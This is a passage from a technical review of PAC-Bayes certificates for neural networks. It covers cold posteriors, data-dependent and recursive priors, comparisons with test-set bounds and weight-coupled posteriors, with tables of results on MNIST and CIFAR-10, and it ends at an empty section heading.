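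Part of the effect comes from the factorised posterior itself. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression, where the exact posterior can be calculated. Suppose a model has two inputs that are always equal in the data. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference, so the exact posterior is narrow for the sum and wide for the difference. A factorised posterior has to give both the same variance. That variance falls in between, which makes it too large for the sum, and the predictions depend only on the sum.

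The problem gets worse with more weights. When Odgers and colleagues used 1,024 weights instead of two, the factorised posterior's predictions were almost as uncertain as the prior's. Lowering the temperature made them agree with the exact posterior's predictions again. The best temperature was higher for inputs unlike the training data, often above 1. They prove these results only for linear models, but a small experiment with neural networks showed the same pattern, with wider uncertainty in a network of 512 units per layer than in one of 16.

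The newest evidence also suggests that the approximation contributes to the cold posterior effect. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared seven approximate methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. They left out data augmentation to rule it out as a cause. Cooling made a pronounced difference to the factorised methods, including Bayes by Backprop, and a smaller one to methods that train a group of networks and push them apart. The factorised methods also had the lowest accuracy, even at their best temperatures. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace, Cauchy or Student-t prior changed little, though Cheng and colleagues kept the priors' settings fixed and didn't test trained or structured priors. But the factorised approximation can't be the whole explanation,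 because Wenzel and colleagues found a strong effect without using one.

PAC-Bayes theory gives a reason not to expect T = 1 to be special. Pitas and Arbel point out in *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) that PAC-Bayes bounds naturally contain a temperature, which need not equal 1. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023), also by Pitas and Arbel, adds that the Bayesian loss fixes this temperature at 1, which may not be the best choice for a finite data set. This makes some cooling reasonable, but it doesn't justify factors like 0.001. The bound they use also contains a term that depends on the temperature, like the 1/(8η) above, which limits how far cooling can improve the guarantee for losses between 0 and 1.

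### When a factor improves the certificate

García-Pérez and colleagues see the factor as a way to correct a training loss whose gradient points in the wrong direction. In the gradient of the exact certificate, given in the second section, call the weight on the training error's gradient c_L and the weight on K's gradient c_K. A looser loss has the same two gradients with different weights, b_L and b_K. Multiplying the second gradient by

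η = (c_K · b_L) / (c_L · b_K)

makes the two sums point in the same direction. With this factor, any minimum of the exact certificate is also a point where the gradient of the looser loss is zero, and García-Pérez and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a good minimum remains a minimum.

The best factor depends on the loss. In the worked example from the second section, with a training error of 2% and a KL term of 300 nats, it is about 0.3 for the classic loss and 0.7 for the quadratic loss. For the λ loss with λ fixed at 1, it is about 1.1, because that loss gives the KL term too little weight. Since the factor can exceed 1, García-Pérez and colleagues prefer the name "KL modulating". The formula depends on the training error and KL term at the solution, which people don't know in advance, so in practice they search for η. García-Pérez and colleagues would rather estimate the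 relationship between the gradients directly, as they do in their correction for the error rate.

In the MNIST experiment where all three losses ended with certificates of 31.5%, the factor on the KL term was tuned for each loss. Before tuning, the certificates were 34.5% for the quadratic loss, 32.9% for r + K + √(2rK) and 32.5% for the inverted binary kl. The paper doesn't list the factors, but the change in the KL terms suggests whether they were above or below 1. KL/n rose from 0.083 to 0.107 for the quadratic loss, which suggests a factor below 1. It fell from 0.164 to 0.117 for r + K + √(2rK) and from 0.136 to 0.114 for the inverted kl, which suggests factors above 1. If the gradient of the inverted kl had been exact, the best factor for that loss would have been 1, so some mismatch probably remained in the estimated error rate or in the training itself.

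The agreement between the three losses makes sense on a plot of the lowest training error the network can reach for each size of the KL term. Each loss combines these two quantities, so changing η moves the solution along the same curve, and the theorem gives its best certificate at the same point on that curve whichever loss is used. A factor on the KL term can correct a loss that stops at the wrong point, or move further along the curve to a more accurate network with a weaker certificate. It can't lower the KL term of a given posterior, which depends only on Q and P. Lowering the curve requires a different prior or a different family of posteriors.

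## Does training the prior on part of the data solve the problem?

A prior trained on data gives certificates close to the test error, even for networks with millions of weights. The learner trains the prior on n₀ of the n examples and evaluates the bound on the other m = n − n₀. But when the prior is well trained, the posterior stays close to it, and on image data a plain test-set bound on the same m examples gives a tighter guarantee.

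### How the split works

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Train an ordinary network on n₀ examples. Its weights become the means of the prior, and every weight gets the same spread σ₀.
2. Start the posterior at the prior and train its means and spreads on one of the PAC-Bayes losses, using all n examples.
3. Compute the certificate from the m examples that the prior has not seen.

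The certificate comes from the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem with m in place of n and the empirical risk measured only on the m examples not used to train the prior. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives this version in full. The posterior may depend on all n examples because the inequality holds for every posterior. The training loss in step 2 is no longer a valid bound, because it includes error on examples used to train the prior, but this doesn't affect the certificate. A prior trained in the ordinary way in step 1 overfits easily, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use dropout, which switches off random units during training, for the prior but not for the posterior.

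Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor introduced the split in 2007 for support vector machines, and Parrado-Hernández and colleagues developed it further in 2012. But the split reduces the denominator from n to m, and Ambroladze and colleagues had already found that the better prior did not always make up for this.

Alquier describes another way to get data into the prior besides splitting the sample, using "localised" priors, which go back to Olivier Catoni. The theorem allows a prior proportional to exp(−βR(w)), because the true risk R(w) depends on the data distribution and not on the sample. Nobody can compute this prior, since R(w) is unknown, but the empirical risk r(w) can replace R(w) if the bound is adjusted too. Alquier knows of no application of this technique to neural networks.

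In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), Dziugaite and Roy instead train the prior on all the data, using a differentially private algorithm. The output distribution of such an algorithm barely changes when a single example changes, and a parameter ε limits the change. The resulting prior behaves almost as if it depended only on the data distribution, so the theorem still holds with a correction that adds roughly ε²/2 to the right-hand side of the bound. With n = 60,000 and ε = 0.1, the correction equals about 300 extra nats of KL.

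Finding an accurate prior with a small ε is difficult. Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that this algorithm is private in the limit of infinitely many steps, but that Dziugaite and Roy had no guarantee for a finite run. On MNIST, the stochastic predictor with the best certificate (21%) had a test error of 12%. A less noisy version had a test error of 6% but a certificate of 65%.

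### Why data can beat the best data-free prior

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) show in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* that a data-dependent prior is more than a substitute for knowing the data distribution, because even someone who knew the distribution could benefit from splitting the data.

Dziugaite and colleagues analyse bounds that are a weighted sum of the training error and KL/n, such as the λ bound with a fixed λ. For a fixed learning algorithm, the data-free prior that minimises the expected KL term is the average of the posteriors the algorithm would produce over all possible samples. They call it the oracle prior, because only someone who knows the data distribution can calculate it. With this prior, the expected KL term is the mutual information I(w; S) between the trained weights w and the sample S, which measures in nats how much the weights reveal about the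 sample.

Now give the prior a part S₀ of the sample, with n₀ examples. The best prior is then the average posterior over all samples that contain S₀, and the expected KL term falls to the conditional mutual information I(w; S | S₀). Apart from a correction for the confidence term and one for any bias in the remaining examples, the split improves the bound when

I(w; S | S₀) / m < I(w; S) / n

If the prior gets 20% of the data, for example, the KL term has to fall by more than 20% for the split to help. It falls by at most 20% if the algorithm treats all its examples alike. The split therefore helps the oracle prior only when the examples in S₀ have more influence on the weights than the rest.

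Dziugaite and colleagues construct such a case with a linear classifier and 100 training examples. A few input features determine the label, and many more are pure noise. The algorithm passes through the data once, adding each example to the weights with a step size of 1/t, so the first example counts a hundred times as much as the last. The first 24 examples therefore contribute about 98% of the variance of the noise in the weights. Without data, even the oracle prior gives a vacuous bound, but a prior that uses these 24 examples gives a bound of about 15%.

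Ordinary neural network training also depends heavily on its early steps. Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks on all the data and on only a first portion of it, starting both runs with the same examples in the same order. The more data the two runs shared, the closer their final weights were. They then gave the prior extra fresh examples to approximate knowing the data distribution. Once the prior had at least 40% of the training data, the extra examples brought it no closer to the final weights, so a learner who doesn't know the distribution loses little by not having them.

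Their certificates improved as a result. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST in the ordinary way, with noise added to the weights afterwards, the best certificate was about 11%, compared with a previous record of 46% for such networks. Longer training made the certificates looser, probably because it moved the weights in ways the prior could not predict.

Training on the bound itself gave even better results. For a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of 600 units, a prior centred on random weights gave a certificate of 30.3% and a test error of 11.6%. A prior trained on 70% of the data gave a certificate of 3.1% and a test error of 2.2%. Dziugaite and colleagues got the 30.3% certificate when they tried to reproduce the 2.3% certificate reported by Rivasplata and colleagues. They could not reproduce it even after corresponding with Rivasplata's team.

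### Certificates close to the test error

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained the best-known results of this kind. The table shows the certificates they published for priors trained on 50% or 70% of the data. The prior's test error is that of the network with the prior's mean weights, and the last column is for the same architecture with ordinary training on nearly all the data.

| Data and network | Prior's share | Loss | Certificate | KL/n | Test error, stochastic | Test error, prior | Test error, ordinary training |
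|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | Quadratic | 2.8% | 0.0010 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | Quadratic | 1.6% | 0.0001 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | Classic | 16.7% | 0.0003 | 14.8% | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | Classic | 29.0% | 0.0035 | 25.4% | 25.2% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | λ | 37.3% | 0.0611 | 23.1% | 25.2% | 19.5% |

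With data-free priors, the two MNIST certificates were 31.6% and 21.7%. The 15-layer CIFAR-10 network has about 13 million weights, and a network of that depth would have a vacuous certificate with a data-free prior. The learned prior solves the problem of the large KL term in that the term almost disappears.

It disappears because the posterior hardly differs from the prior. In the first four rows, training the posterior changed the test error by at most 0.2 points. In the last row, the λ loss let the posterior move further, which lowered the test error by about two points but raised the certificate by eight points compared with the classic loss.

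In a follow-up, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested six data sets, varying the share of the data used to train the prior. The table shows the certificates for three of them.

| Prior's share | MNIST | Spambase | Bioresponse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.1% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 21.3% | 34.4% |
| 25% | 4.7% | 19.7% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 12.7% | 29.1% |
| 75% | 2.8% | 14.4% | 30.5% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 18.2% | 34.5% |

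On MNIST, which has 60,000 training examples, the certificate kept improving as the share of data used to train the prior rose to 90%, since that still left 6,000 examples for the bound. On Spambase and Bioresponse, which have fewer than 5,000 examples each, the best share was 50%.

The certificate also depends on how the prior is trained. In one experiment, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used only a quarter of the MNIST training data and trained the prior on 10% of that quarter. Ordinary training of the prior gave a certificate of 11.0%. Mixup, a data augmentation method that trains on blends of pairs of images, lowered it to 6.5%.

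### Is this a train-test split in disguise?

The obvious objection is that this procedure trains a network on part of the data and tests it on the rest, as in ordinary machine learning, but calls the test set a certification set. The posterior is nominally trained on all the data, but in practice the m examples held back from the prior barely change it.

In the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network, the posterior learned little beyond what the prior had already learned. The prior, trained on half of the data, had a test error of 16.9%, compared with 14.1% for ordinary training on nearly all the data, so learning from the other half could lower the error by about 2.8 points. Training the posterior lowered it by only 0.02 points with the classic loss and 0.7 points with the λ loss.

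If the posterior equals the prior, the KL term is zero and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound becomes a test set bound, though not the tightest one. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) note in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* that its right-hand side is larger than that of the Chernoff bound by ln(2√m)/m. The Chernoff bound is a slightly loosened form of the binomial tail bound, the mistake-counting bound from the first section. The CIFAR-10 network has an error of 15.48% on m = 15,000 examples. With δ = 0.025, the PAC-Bayes bound with a KL term of zero is 16.8%, the Chernoff bound 16.3% and the binomial tail bound 16.1%.

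This calculation also shows that the published certificate of 16.7% is lower than the theorem allows, even for a KL term of zero. The published calculation most likely took n to be the whole training set instead of the part held back from the prior. With that n, the published training errors and KL/n values reproduce the certificates on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Counting only the held-back examples, the certificates would be about 17.6% for the CIFAR-10 network, 3.2% for the fully connected MNIST network and 1.7% for the convolutional one. The KL term of the fully connected network would also be about 60 nats, twice the value obtained by multiplying its KL/n by 30,000. These changes are small, and the certificates are still far better than those with data-free priors.

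The comparison with a plain test is less favourable. Suppose we stop after step 1 of the procedure, keep the ordinary network that would have become the prior's mean, and count its mistakes on the m examples. If its error there equals its error on the standard test set, the binomial bound at the same total confidence of 96.5% is about 2.2% and 1.2% for the two MNIST networks and 15.4% for CIFAR-10, all below the published certificates. These bounds also apply to a single fixed network with no noise in the weights, and computing them takes one pass over the data instead of 150,000 weight samples.

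Dziugaite and colleagues accept that if the goal is only the tightest possible bound, one should train on most of the data and keep a small fraction for a simple test. They defend data-dependent priors on the grounds that a PAC-Bayes bound can help to explain why a network generalises, whereas a test set bound only shows that it does. For instance, a small KL term means that the final weights were predictable from part of the data. This is a good reason to study PAC-Bayes bounds, but not a reason to prefer them to test set bounds as guarantees.

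### Small data sets

The case for PAC-Bayes certificates should be strongest when data is scarce, but the evidence on this is mixed.

*Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* compared PAC-Bayes certificates with test set bounds on four data sets of between 3,751 and 11,183 examples, none of which contained images. The test set bounds used 10% of the data. The PAC-Bayes method used between 50% and 80% of the data to train the prior, whichever share gave the best certificate, and all of the data to train the posterior. The experimenters removed up to 98% of the data at random, and the PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter once most of the data was gone. On the smallest versions of Spambase and Bioresponse, the test set bounds were between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes certificates were below 20% on Spambase and below 50% on Bioresponse.

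Those smallest versions had only 92 and 75 examples, so the test sets had about nine and eight, too few for any method to certify much. The PAC-Bayes certificates used between 20% and 50% of the data, or at least 15 examples, so part of their advantage comes from a larger certification set and not from the theorem. The experimenters report similar results with 20% of the data held out. That comparison is fairer, but the test set is still smaller in most cases.

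Foong and colleagues compared both methods on artificial classification tasks with one input feature and 30 to 60 examples, which are simple enough to optimise everything numerically. For each kind of bound, they trained a system across many such tasks to choose the learning algorithm that would make the guarantee as tight as possible. For PAC-Bayes, the system also chose the prior and the form of the bound. The PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the Chernoff bound, but the binomial bound was tighter than both.

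They also proved a limit on how tight PAC-Bayes bounds can get. Most known bounds follow from a general theorem by Pascal Germain and colleagues, which lets one choose the convex function that compares r(Q) with R(Q). The PAC-Bayes-kl bound uses the binary kl. For any function fixed in advance, the expected bound is at least the expected value of the PAC-Bayes-kl formula without the ln(2√n) term. When the KL term is zero, that formula is the Chernoff bound, so no bound in this family can match the binomial bound in that case. PAC-Bayes bounds would need a new kind of proof to beat the best test set bounds.

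The missing term matters a lot in small samples. With 30 examples, no mistakes and δ = 0.1, both test set bounds are 7.4%, while the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 14.5% even with a KL term of zero.

*Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* attributes its disagreement with Foong and colleagues to its use of real data and trained networks, where they used artificial tasks. The size of the test sets probably also explains much of the disagreement. A fair comparison on real data would choose the best share of data to hold out for each method, which neither paper does.

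### Recursive PAC-Bayes

A single split also wastes information, because the certificate doesn't use the evidence that the prior's training examples provide about how good the prior is. It makes no distinction between a prior trained on 100 examples and one trained on 30,000. In Bayesian statistics, by contrast, one can update a posterior in stages, using each stage's posterior as the next stage's prior, without losing information.

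Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way to do something similar with PAC-Bayes bounds. Let P₁ be a prior trained on the first part of the data and Q the final posterior. For any factor γ,

R(Q) = [R(Q) − γR(P₁)] + γR(P₁)

R(P₁) on the right is the risk of a stochastic predictor, like R(Q) on the left. P₁ is the prior for Q, but it is also a posterior relative to an earlier, data-free prior P₀. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem therefore bounds R(P₁) using all n examples, including those used to train P₁, with KL(P₁||P₀) as the KL term. The bound on the bracket can only use examples that weren't used to train P₁, and its KL term is KL(Q||P₁), which is small if P₁ is a good prior for Q.

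The bracket is a difference between two error rates, and it is easier to estimate than either rate because both predictors tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. For each example, one draws a network from Q and another from P₁. With γ = 1/2, the example contributes 1 if only Q's network is wrong, 1/2 if both are, 0 if neither is, and −1/2 if only P₁'s network is. Wu and colleagues split this contribution into three yes/no variables and apply the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem to each.

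One can apply the same decomposition to R(P₁), and so on. With T stages, the data falls into T chunks, and stage t produces a distribution P_t from the first t chunks. The bound B_t on its risk is

B_t = E_t + γ·B_{t−1}

where E_t bounds the difference R(P_t) − γR(P_{t−1}) on chunks t to T. Each stage gets a share δ/T of the failure probability. The factor γ must not depend on the chunks that evaluate the difference.

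In their experiments, Wu and colleagues used γ = 1/2 and made the early chunks small. This is how the bound developed over eight stages on MNIST:

| Stage | Examples in the chunk | Examples in the bound | KL/n | Bound on the risk | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 469 | 60,000 | 0.009 | 61.2% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 469 | 59,532 | 0.031 | 42.1% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 937 | 59,063 | 0.013 | 33.6% | 14.6% |
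| 4 | 1,875 | 58,125 | 0.005 | 26.7% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 3,750 | 56,250 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 7,500 | 52,500 | 0.001 | 18.5% | 10.4% |
| 7 | 15,000 | 45,000 | 0.0008 | 16.6% | 9.9% |
| 8 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0.0006 | 15.8% | 9.7% |

The recursion reduces how much the KL terms of the early stages add to the final certificate. Most of the movement away from random weights happens in stage 2, where the KL term is about 1,800 nats. But the recursion halves the bound from that stage six more times, so it adds less than one percentage point to the final certificate. By the last stage, the KL term is about 18 nats.

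The next table compares the certificates with those of other methods in the same experiments. The "excess loss" method, which Zakaria Mhammedi and colleagues proposed in 2019, also bounds a difference in loss, but between the posterior and one fixed network trained on the first half of the data.

| Method | MNIST certificate | MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST certificate | Fashion-MNIST test error |
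|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior | 45.7% | 33.5% | 46.4% | 38.4% |
| Prior trained on half the data | 40.8% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 41.3% |
| The same, with excess loss | 19.2% | 15.1% | 34.2% | 28.5% |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 32.1% | 13.9% | 40.4% | 26.6% |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 15.8% | 9.7% | 24.2% | 19.2% |

The eight-stage version is the best in this table, but its 15.8% is far worse than the certificates of about 3% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got on MNIST from a single split. The difference comes from how the prior was trained. Wu and colleagues trained the prior in the second row by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound, so the KL term held it close to random weights, while Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained theirs in the ordinary way, without a KL term. The experiments therefore show that recursion helps when every stage trains on a bound, but not that it beats a good prior from ordinary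 training.

With γ = 0, the recursive bound reduces to the ordinary bound with a data-dependent prior, apart from a slightly larger logarithmic term. A learner could try several values of γ, including 0, and use a union bound to account for the choice. Wu and colleagues left the tuning of γ for later work.

The recursion itself also adds some looseness. In the last stages on MNIST, the measured difference is about 5.0 points and the bound on it is 7.4, a surplus of about 2.4 points. Each stage adds a similar surplus and carries over half of the previous stage's total, so the accumulated surplus approaches about 4.8 points as the number of stages grows. A smaller γ would reduce this accumulation but also lose some of the advantage of estimating a difference.

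### Recursive certificates for trained control policies

*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) applies the recursion to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In an actor-critic method, one network (the actor) chooses the actions and another (the critic) estimates the future reward.

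They train the actor in the usual way, without a PAC-Bayes bound, and then freeze it. Next they run it for 100 episodes in a simulator and record the discounted return (the total later reward, with distant rewards counting less) from the states it visits. They then fit a network with a distribution over its last-layer weights to predict this return, in up to six recursive stages. The certificate is an upper limit on the squared error of these predictions. It doesn't limit how often the robot falls over, and a policy with a consistently low return could have an excellent certificate.

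Across five simulated robots, six-stage certificates were generally the tightest. For a humanoid robot, they were about as tight as non-recursive certificates computed from twice as many data points. This matters for physical robots, where each test run takes time and money. For fully trained policies, the correlation between the certificates and the actual prediction errors was above 0.9 in almost all environments.

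The weak point is the assumption that examples are independent. Successive states in an episode are strongly related, so Tasdighi and colleagues keep only some of them. Thinning reduces the dependence but can't remove it, because all the states in an episode share the same starting conditions and early random events. With only 100 episodes, the number of independent observations may be much closer to 100 than to the number of states in the data set. If so, the certificates are tighter than the theorem justifies.

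## Can coupling the weights make the KL term smaller?

"Weight coupling" has no fixed meaning in the literature and covers any prior or posterior in which the weights depend on one another, because they share values, have correlated noise or come from common factors. Coupling the posterior can lower the KL term by allowing more noise in directions that barely affect the predictions. Experimental gains so far are modest. On MNIST, the best coupled posteriors improve data-free certificates by about one to four percentage points, and no one appears to have shown a tighter certificate for a large network through coupling alone.

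### Correlation adds to the KL term

With a factorised prior, the KL term splits into two parts:

KL(Q||P) = [KL(q₁||p₁) + KL(q₂||p₂) + …] + TC(Q)

Here qᵢ and pᵢ are the marginals, the distributions of weight i on its own under Q and P. TC(Q) is the total correlation, the KL divergence between Q and the factorised distribution with the same marginals. The identity follows from writing ln(Q/P) as ln(Q/(q₁q₂…)) plus the sum of all the ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), and averaging over Q. The total correlation is zero if the weights are independent and positive otherwise, so adding dependence to a posterior without changing its marginals raises the KL term.

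For a Gaussian posterior, TC(Q) is −½ ln det C, where C is the correlation matrix of the weights. For two weights with correlation ρ, this is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), or 0.83 nats if ρ = 0.9.

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks?*, worked this out for whole layers. In their posterior, every weight keeps the prior's variance, and the corresponding incoming weights of any two units in a layer have the same correlation ρ. For a layer with N units and D inputs, the total correlation is

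−(D/2) · [(N − 1) ln(1 − ρ) + ln(1 + (N − 1)ρ)]

The formula in the 2020 paper lacks the factor of ½. With that factor included, the result for 784 inputs, 600 units and ρ = 0.1 is about 23,100 nats, almost three times the KL term of the whole fully connected MNIST network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained with a data-free prior.

Jin and colleagues prove that the KL term rises with ρ. They use the result to rank networks by how well they should generalise, and to build a training penalty on similarity between units. On Fashion-MNIST the penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 87.1% to 87.9%. But they set ρ to the average cosine similarity between the units' trained weight vectors. Those vectors are the means of the posterior, while C describes the noise around the means. Two units can have similar weights and independent noise, so the learner can choose such a posterior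 and avoid the extra nats. The result therefore shows that correlating the noise raises the KL term when the marginals are fixed, but not that a network with similar units must have a weak certificate.

A follow-up paper, *Weight Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2022), allows any pattern of correlations within a layer. It defines the "weight volume" as det C, so the KL term contains ½ ln(1/volume), which is the total correlation again. Its main claim is that dropout helps networks generalise by reducing these correlations. In one MNIST network, the volume was 0.16 without dropout and 0.32 with it. Those volumes add 0.92 and 0.57 nats to the KL term, and a difference of about a third of a nat has no visible effect on a certificate. The analysis also fixes every weight's variance, which rules out the only way coupling the posterior can help.

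### Noise that doesn't affect the loss

Suppose a network's predictions depend only on the sum of m weights, each with prior variance 1 and a posterior mean equal to its prior mean. The sum divided by √m also has prior variance 1. Suppose also that the network is accurate only if the posterior variance of this scaled sum is at most 0.01.

With a factorised posterior, the variance of the scaled sum is the average of the weights' variances. The KL term is smallest when every weight has a variance of 0.01, which adds ½(ln 100 + 0.01 − 1) = 1.81 nats for each of the m weights. A coupled posterior can instead keep a variance of 1 in every direction except that of the sum, so its KL term is 1.81 nats in total, compared with 1,808 nats for the factorised posterior when m = 1,000.

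The identity still holds in this example. Under the coupled posterior, each of the 1,000 weights has a marginal variance of 0.999, so the marginals contribute almost nothing to the KL term and nearly all of the 1.81 nats is total correlation. The correlation between any two weights is only about −0.001, but across 1,000 weights that is enough to constrain their sum tightly.

A training loss doesn't demand a fixed precision, however. It weighs the noise against the KL term. Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, gives the best Gaussian posterior for this trade-off when the loss is roughly quadratic around the trained weights. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and let c again be the reduction in training loss that justifies one extra nat. The best covariance matrix Σ then satisfies

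Σ⁻¹ = I/σ₀² + H/c

which is the matrix version of the single-weight formula in the fourth section. Adding up the KL term and the loss from the noise, measured in nats, gives a total of ½ ln(1 + σ₀²h/c) for each eigenvalue h of H. For the best factorised posterior, the total has the same form, but with the diagonal entries of H in place of the eigenvalues. By Hadamard's inequality, this total is never smaller. The difference is large when H has a few large eigenvalues whose directions are spread over many weights.

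In the example with 1,000 weights, if 0.01 is the best variance for the scaled sum, the total is 2.3 nats for the coupled posterior and 47 nats for the factorised one. Only about 2 of those 47 nats are KL. The rest is extra loss, because the best factorised posterior barely narrows the distributions of the weights and so leaves the sum noisy. In a real network, coupling may therefore reduce the training error more than the KL term.

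Real loss surfaces have this kind of structure. Several groups have found that the Hessian of a classifier often has about as many large eigenvalues as there are classes. In *Dissecting Hessian*, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that the Hessian of a single layer is close to a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other how the loss curves with its outputs. (A Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other.) This makes coupling practical, because a full covariance matrix for a layer of 784 inputs and 600 units has about 220 billion entries, while the two small matrices together have under a million. They report that using this structure improves the bound of Dziugaite and Roy. Some of the structure is weaker in networks with batch normalisation, which many larger image networks use.

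With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation σ₀, moving the posterior mean a distance d from the prior mean adds d²/(2σ₀²) nats to the KL term, whatever the posterior's covariance. Coupling the weights can reduce this part only indirectly, by letting the learner choose a larger σ₀ if the network tolerates coupled noise better.

### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Pitas wanted to know which part of Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 method made the certificates non-vacuous. He used fully connected networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with each dataset's ten classes either kept separate or merged into five or two. He kept the posterior means at the trained weights and varied only the centre of the prior and the spreads.

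The improvement on MNIST came from moving the prior's centre from zero to the random initial weights. Giving each weight its own trained spread gained almost nothing over a single spread for the whole network. Poor optimisation was part of the reason, since calculating the best factorised spreads directly from the quadratic approximation improved the MNIST bounds by 5 to 10%. Choosing the prior's spreads in the same way improved them by another 5 to 10%. The resulting bounds aren't valid, because the prior then depends on the data, but they show roughly how much a better factorised prior could achieve. The bounds were still far from tight, and on CIFAR-10 they were all vacuous.

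He then correlated the noise in the incoming weights of each unit, using a simplified Kronecker structure that needs only the layer's inputs. At low to medium training errors, the bounds improved by 8.2%, 7.5% and 4.4% on MNIST with ten, five and two classes. These gains are relative to the invalid factorised bounds, so the gains over valid ones should be larger. He kept the posterior means fixed in these experiments, so the results don't show what coupling adds when the learner trains the whole posterior on a bound.

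Huang, Touati and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow*, ran that test on ten-class MNIST. Their prior is a factorised Gaussian centred on the random initial weights, with the same spread for every weight. Their correlated Gaussian posterior draws a layer's weight matrix as

W = M + A(E ∘ S)B

M contains the means, E is a matrix of independent noise, and S contains a standard deviation for each weight. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The trained matrices A and B then mix the noise across rows and columns. A second version replaces A and B with invertible nonlinear functions (a normalising flow), so the posterior is no longer Gaussian.

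The table gives results for networks trained on a weighted sum of the training error and the KL term, similar to the λ loss, with the weight tuned during training. The fully connected networks have 600 units per hidden layer, and LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network.

| Network | Posterior | Training error | KL term (nats) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Factorised | 8.0% | 5,001 | 24.1% |
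| One hidden layer | Correlated Gaussian | 8.1% | 4,334 | 22.9% |
| One hidden layer | Flow | 6.0% | 4,725 | 20.4% |
| Two hidden layers | Factorised | 7.7% | 6,555 | 26.4% |
| Two hidden layers | Correlated Gaussian | 8.3% | 5,996 | 26.4% |
| Two hidden layers | Flow | 5.9% | 5,921 | 22.5% |
| LeNet-5 | Factorised | 2.1% | 3,177 | 10.8% |
| LeNet-5 | Correlated Gaussian | 2.0% | 2,913 | 10.1% |
| LeNet-5 | Flow | 2.0% | 2,873 | 10.0% |

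Coupling lowered the KL term in every case, by 6% to 13%. With the flow, the fully connected networks also made about a quarter fewer training mistakes, which accounts for much of the improvement in their certificates. But most of the gap between the certificate and the test error remained. For the network with one hidden layer, it was 16.3 points with the factorised posterior and 14.6 with the flow.

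The KL term of a flow has no formula, so Huang and colleagues estimate it from samples, and a strict certificate has to allow for the error in that estimate. They prove a limit on the error, but the limit is very loose. By a rough calculation, for a network with one hidden layer, 150,000 samples and a flow that doesn't stretch distances, it is nearly 5,000 nats, as large as the KL term itself. The published certificates do not allow for a correction of this size. The real sampling error is probably tiny, so the flow results are good estimates but not strict guarantees. The correlated Gaussian avoids this problem because its KL term has an exact formula. With the classic loss, it lowered the certificate from 23.8% to 21.7% for one hidden layer and from 25.9% to 25.3% for two.

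The LeNet-5 certificates are lower than the 11.6% that Lotfi and colleagues reached on MNIST by compression. Coupling isn't the main reason, because the factorised posterior already achieves 10.8%. The training loss is a more likely reason. Huang and colleagues divide the cross-entropy by ln 10 ≈ 2.3, while Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues divide it by 11.5, so Huang and colleagues' training gives the cross-entropy about five times as much weight relative to the KL term.

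### Tied scales

A simpler idea is to make groups of weights share a standard deviation. The noise in each weight is still independent, so this isn't coupling in the strict sense. Sharing can't improve the best possible certificate for a given prior, because every posterior with shared standard deviations is also an ordinary factorised posterior. It can only make the posterior smaller to store and easier to train.

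Huang and colleagues tied the standard deviations of the weights by making each one the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. A layer with 784 inputs and 600 units then needs 1,384 numbers for its standard deviations instead of 470,400. On LeNet-5, tying raised the KL term from 3,177 to 3,477 nats, the training error from 2.1% to 3.0% and the certificate from 10.8% to 13.0%. In ordinary Bayesian training of the same architecture, the tied version had the lower test error, 0.67% compared with 0.92%, perhaps because it had fewer parameters to optimise. Pitas got almost the same results with one standard deviation for the whole network as with factorised ones, but the latter were poorly optimised and his means were fixed, so the comparison was easier for the tied version.

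### Coupling the prior as well

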